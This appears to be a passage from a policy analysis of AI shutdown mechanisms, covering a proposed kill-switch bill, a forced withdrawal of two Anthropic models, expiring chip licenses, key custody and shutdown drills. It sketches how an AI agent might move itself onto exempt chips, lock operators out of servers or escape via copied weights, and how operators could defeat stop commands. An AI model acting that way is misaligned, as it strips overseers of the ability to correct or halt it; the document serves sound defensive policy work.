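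In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended; otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the Senate blocked a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September, when Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance it. A single objection defeats such a request, so the result is weak evidence of how a vote would go.

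### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models without any special law or switch. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It withdrew them worldwide within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

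The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

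The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review describes it as an "is informed" letter, a letter notifying a company that it needs an export license. The government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips, but it is unclear whether a reply from a model on a US server to a user abroad counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

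Legal authority, though disputed, was enough because Anthropic controlled the servers and obeyed. The case was also easier than many emergencies because the models were not resisting shutdown and no attack was under way. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, it could not have withdrawn the copies.

The episode also shows that a shutdown can cut off too many users. An order about foreign users also cut off Americans, and Legion told the court that losing access threatened its business. A switch in the chips would have been even less selective.

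*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a graduated alternative. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards would lead to a patch and closer monitoring, and a more serious one to restricted access. For an acute threat, a new agency would have 72 hours to check the evidence before issuing a temporary order, and 30 days to justify the order in writing. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. This safeguard would limit mistakes better than H.R. 9917 does, but 72 hours is a long time to wait if an attack has already begun.

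### How long expiring licenses would take

To stop a cluster that depends on offline licenses, the issuer stops renewing them. Suppose each license lasts L days of normal use, each chip renews only when its license runs out, and renewals are spread evenly over time. After t days without renewals, the share of chips still running is

1 − t / L.

With 30-day licenses, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the order, and a tenth after 27 days. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the chips would run for 15 more days on average, or 1.5 million chip-days in total. A very large training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.2 million chip-days at full speed, so the operator could in principle finish another one after the order, although chips dropping out would make this difficult.

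The table quantifies the trade-off between shutting chips down quickly and avoiding accidental shutdowns. Its last column shows what happens if the licensing service fails for 12 hours.

| License length | Half the chips have stopped after | All have stopped after | Share of chips stopped by a 12-hour failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 2% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 7% |
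| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 100% |

Shorter licenses also need more renewals, each of which can fail. For 100,000 chips, 30-day licenses require about 3,300 renewals a day, and one-hour licenses require 2.4 million. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, the system with 30-day licenses would lose a chip every three days and the one with one-hour licenses would lose 240 a day, unless the chips retried successfully before their licenses expired.

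Honest operators could protect themselves against server failures by renewing early. If every chip renewed its 30-day license when half of it was left, a failure of up to 15 days would stop nothing. But an emergency order to refuse renewals would also have no effect for 15 days, and half the chips would still be running after 22. A refused renewal and a server failure affect a chip in the same way, so any reserve that keeps it running through a failure also keeps it running after an emergency order.

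The issuer could make every license expire at the same time each week, such as midnight on Sunday. A shutdown order given on Saturday would stop the whole cluster in about a day, but one given on Monday would take almost a week. If the service failed on Sunday night, all the chips would stop together.

A better design might combine the two kinds of switch. A signed stop command could halt connected chips within seconds, and expiring licenses could stop those that never received it. The command would work quickly if the operator cooperated and kept the chips connected, but a hostile operator could block it and keep the chips running until their licenses expired.

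### Mistaken shutdowns

Renting 100,000 B300s at $7.19 an hour each costs about $17 million a day, so even a short mistaken shutdown would be expensive. The harm to people could be worse if hospitals or power companies lost a service they relied on. H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to consider this risk when writing the rules.

Exempting chips that run essential services, such as hospitals, would keep those services running during a shutdown, but an operator that wanted to resist could move the dangerous system to the exempt chips, or a capable AI agent might do so itself. Backups on separate machines are safer, provided that hospitals test them in advance.

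Officials could also slow the chips before stopping them, to give essential users time to switch, but this would also warn the dangerous system's operator. Slowing the chips might not stop the system, because 100,000 chips at 1% of their normal speed still have the computing power of 1,000 at full speed, which could be enough to run a finished model.

### Cutting power, networks or cloud access

The table compares chip licenses with other ways to stop a system whose location is known. The times are rough guesses.

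| Method | Likely time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator shuts the system down | Minutes to hours | The operator may refuse or lose control |
| The cloud company cuts off the customer | Minutes to hours | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Engineers disconnect the network | Minutes to hours | The chips keep computing inside the building |
| Engineers cut the power | Hours | Backup generators, and harm to other customers |
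| The issuer stops renewing chip licenses | Days to weeks | Old or altered chips keep running |

Cutting off access can be precise. According to Axios, the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. The switch would not stop an agent that had acquired other credentials or copied itself elsewhere.

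Disconnecting the network stops a system from attacking outside computers through that connection, but it also stops commands from reaching the chips. Officials with a remote switch should therefore use it before they cut the connection. Once disconnected, the chips would gradually stop as their licenses expired, unless someone brought in renewals by hand.

If copies of the AI system had spread around the world, governments might consider measures much more drastic than a chip switch. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a worldwide internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and specialized AI tools to fight the system. According to a summary by 112.ua, a complete internet shutdown may be practically impossible because the internet has so many cables and alternative routes. A shutdown would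 also stop honest users' chips from renewing their licenses online.

### When a chip control would add something

Chip controls add little when the operator is a cooperative company in the United States. Even if the company refused to shut a system down, the government could get a court order, send officers to the data center and have the power cut. An uncooperative operator in another country is harder to reach, and penalties of $20 million a day may not deter it. An issuer could refuse renewals without anyone entering the building, but holders of smuggled chips are the most likely to have defeated the control.

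The operator could also lose control of its own computers. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses as science fiction a scenario in which an AI system changes the passwords on its servers and locks its operators out. If that happened, shutdown software on those servers might not work, but a chip that needed a license signed elsewhere would eventually stop, as long as the system could not reach the signing key or disable the check.

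**Copied model weights** are harder to shut down. H.R. 9917 requires developers to maintain control over their own systems, but a developer cannot shut down a stolen copy on someone else's machines. Officials could use chip licenses to stop the copy if they knew which chips were running it, but attestation would not identify those chips. If the copy was running on 1,000 of five million licensed chips and nobody knew which, officials would have to stop all five million, or 5,000 for each chip running the copy.

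Old chips would also remain available. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world already has the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s. New chips with licenses would soon provide most of the world's computing power, but an escaped AI system would need only a tiny fraction of the old ones.

**An agreement between states** suits chip licenses better, because the parties could plan ahead and accept a delay of days or weeks. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness described an AI off-switch as the technical, institutional and legal capacity to impose restrictions if governments decided to. Countries that agreed to pause the largest training runs could refuse licenses for large clusters while still issuing them for hospitals and small users. Axios reports that CNAS thought countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had such controls. Countries that make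 their own chips would have to join, because otherwise the agreement would restrain only their rivals.

### Who would hold the keys?

Whoever holds the key that signs licenses decides which chips can run. Under a proposal summarized on Slashdot, a regulator would renew the licenses and the chipmaker would administer them. Criminals might exploit a badly designed switch, according to the proposal. The break-in at the Texas car dealership shows the danger of letting one person act alone.

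A group can share the power instead. Suppose five organizations each hold part of the key for a stop command. Each has a 90% chance of responding within an hour and a 1% chance of having lost its part to attackers.

| Who must sign a stop command | Chance it can go out within an hour | Chance attackers can send one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| Any three of the five | 99.1% | 0.001% |
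| All five | 59% | Almost zero |

Requiring three signatures is much safer than requiring one, and nearly as fast. But the figures hold only if the organizations fail independently. If all five used the same software, one flaw could expose every part of the key.

With expiring licenses, the same rule has the opposite effect, because the organizations sign to keep chips running. If all five must sign each renewal, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. If three signatures are enough, the chips stop only when three organizations refuse or are offline at once. Countries might insist on a veto over each other's renewals, but every veto adds another way for the chips to stop by accident.

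A thief who stole the renewal key could keep forbidden chips running, and one who stole the key for stop commands could halt honest users' chips and demand a ransom. Keeping the two keys apart, and using separate ones for each region, would limit the damage from a single theft. The signing machines should also be offline and out of reach of the AI systems they are meant to control.

The authorized holder might misuse the switch too. In March 2026, after Anthropic tried to restrict military uses of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Rasser writes that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity behind the export order that June, though the argument for reform doesn't depend on it. H.R. 9917 would require a report to Congress and allow court review, but it would not require anyone outside the government to check the evidence first.

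### Drills

The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but doesn't explicitly require them to rehearse. Drills would reveal missing contact details, slow approvals and hospitals without working backups. They should also cover the decision to shut down. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise simulated a meeting of senior US security officials during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants needed above all to know who or what was responsible. Without that information, officials would not know whose chips to stop.

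Confirming that nearly every chip responds to a shutdown command requires a large sample. If 300 randomly chosen chips all stop, officials can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the cluster would, but in a cluster of 100,000 chips that still allows for 1,000 failures. To be equally confident that no more than about ten chips would fail, officials would have to stop about 30,000 without a single failure, and few companies would want to do that often.

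Operators could run such tests during planned maintenance, or on new chips before customers start using them. But an operator that secretly planned to resist a shutdown would comply with every test. To find out whether the switch works against such an operator, the issuer would have to give skilled engineers the chips and pay them to try to defeat it.
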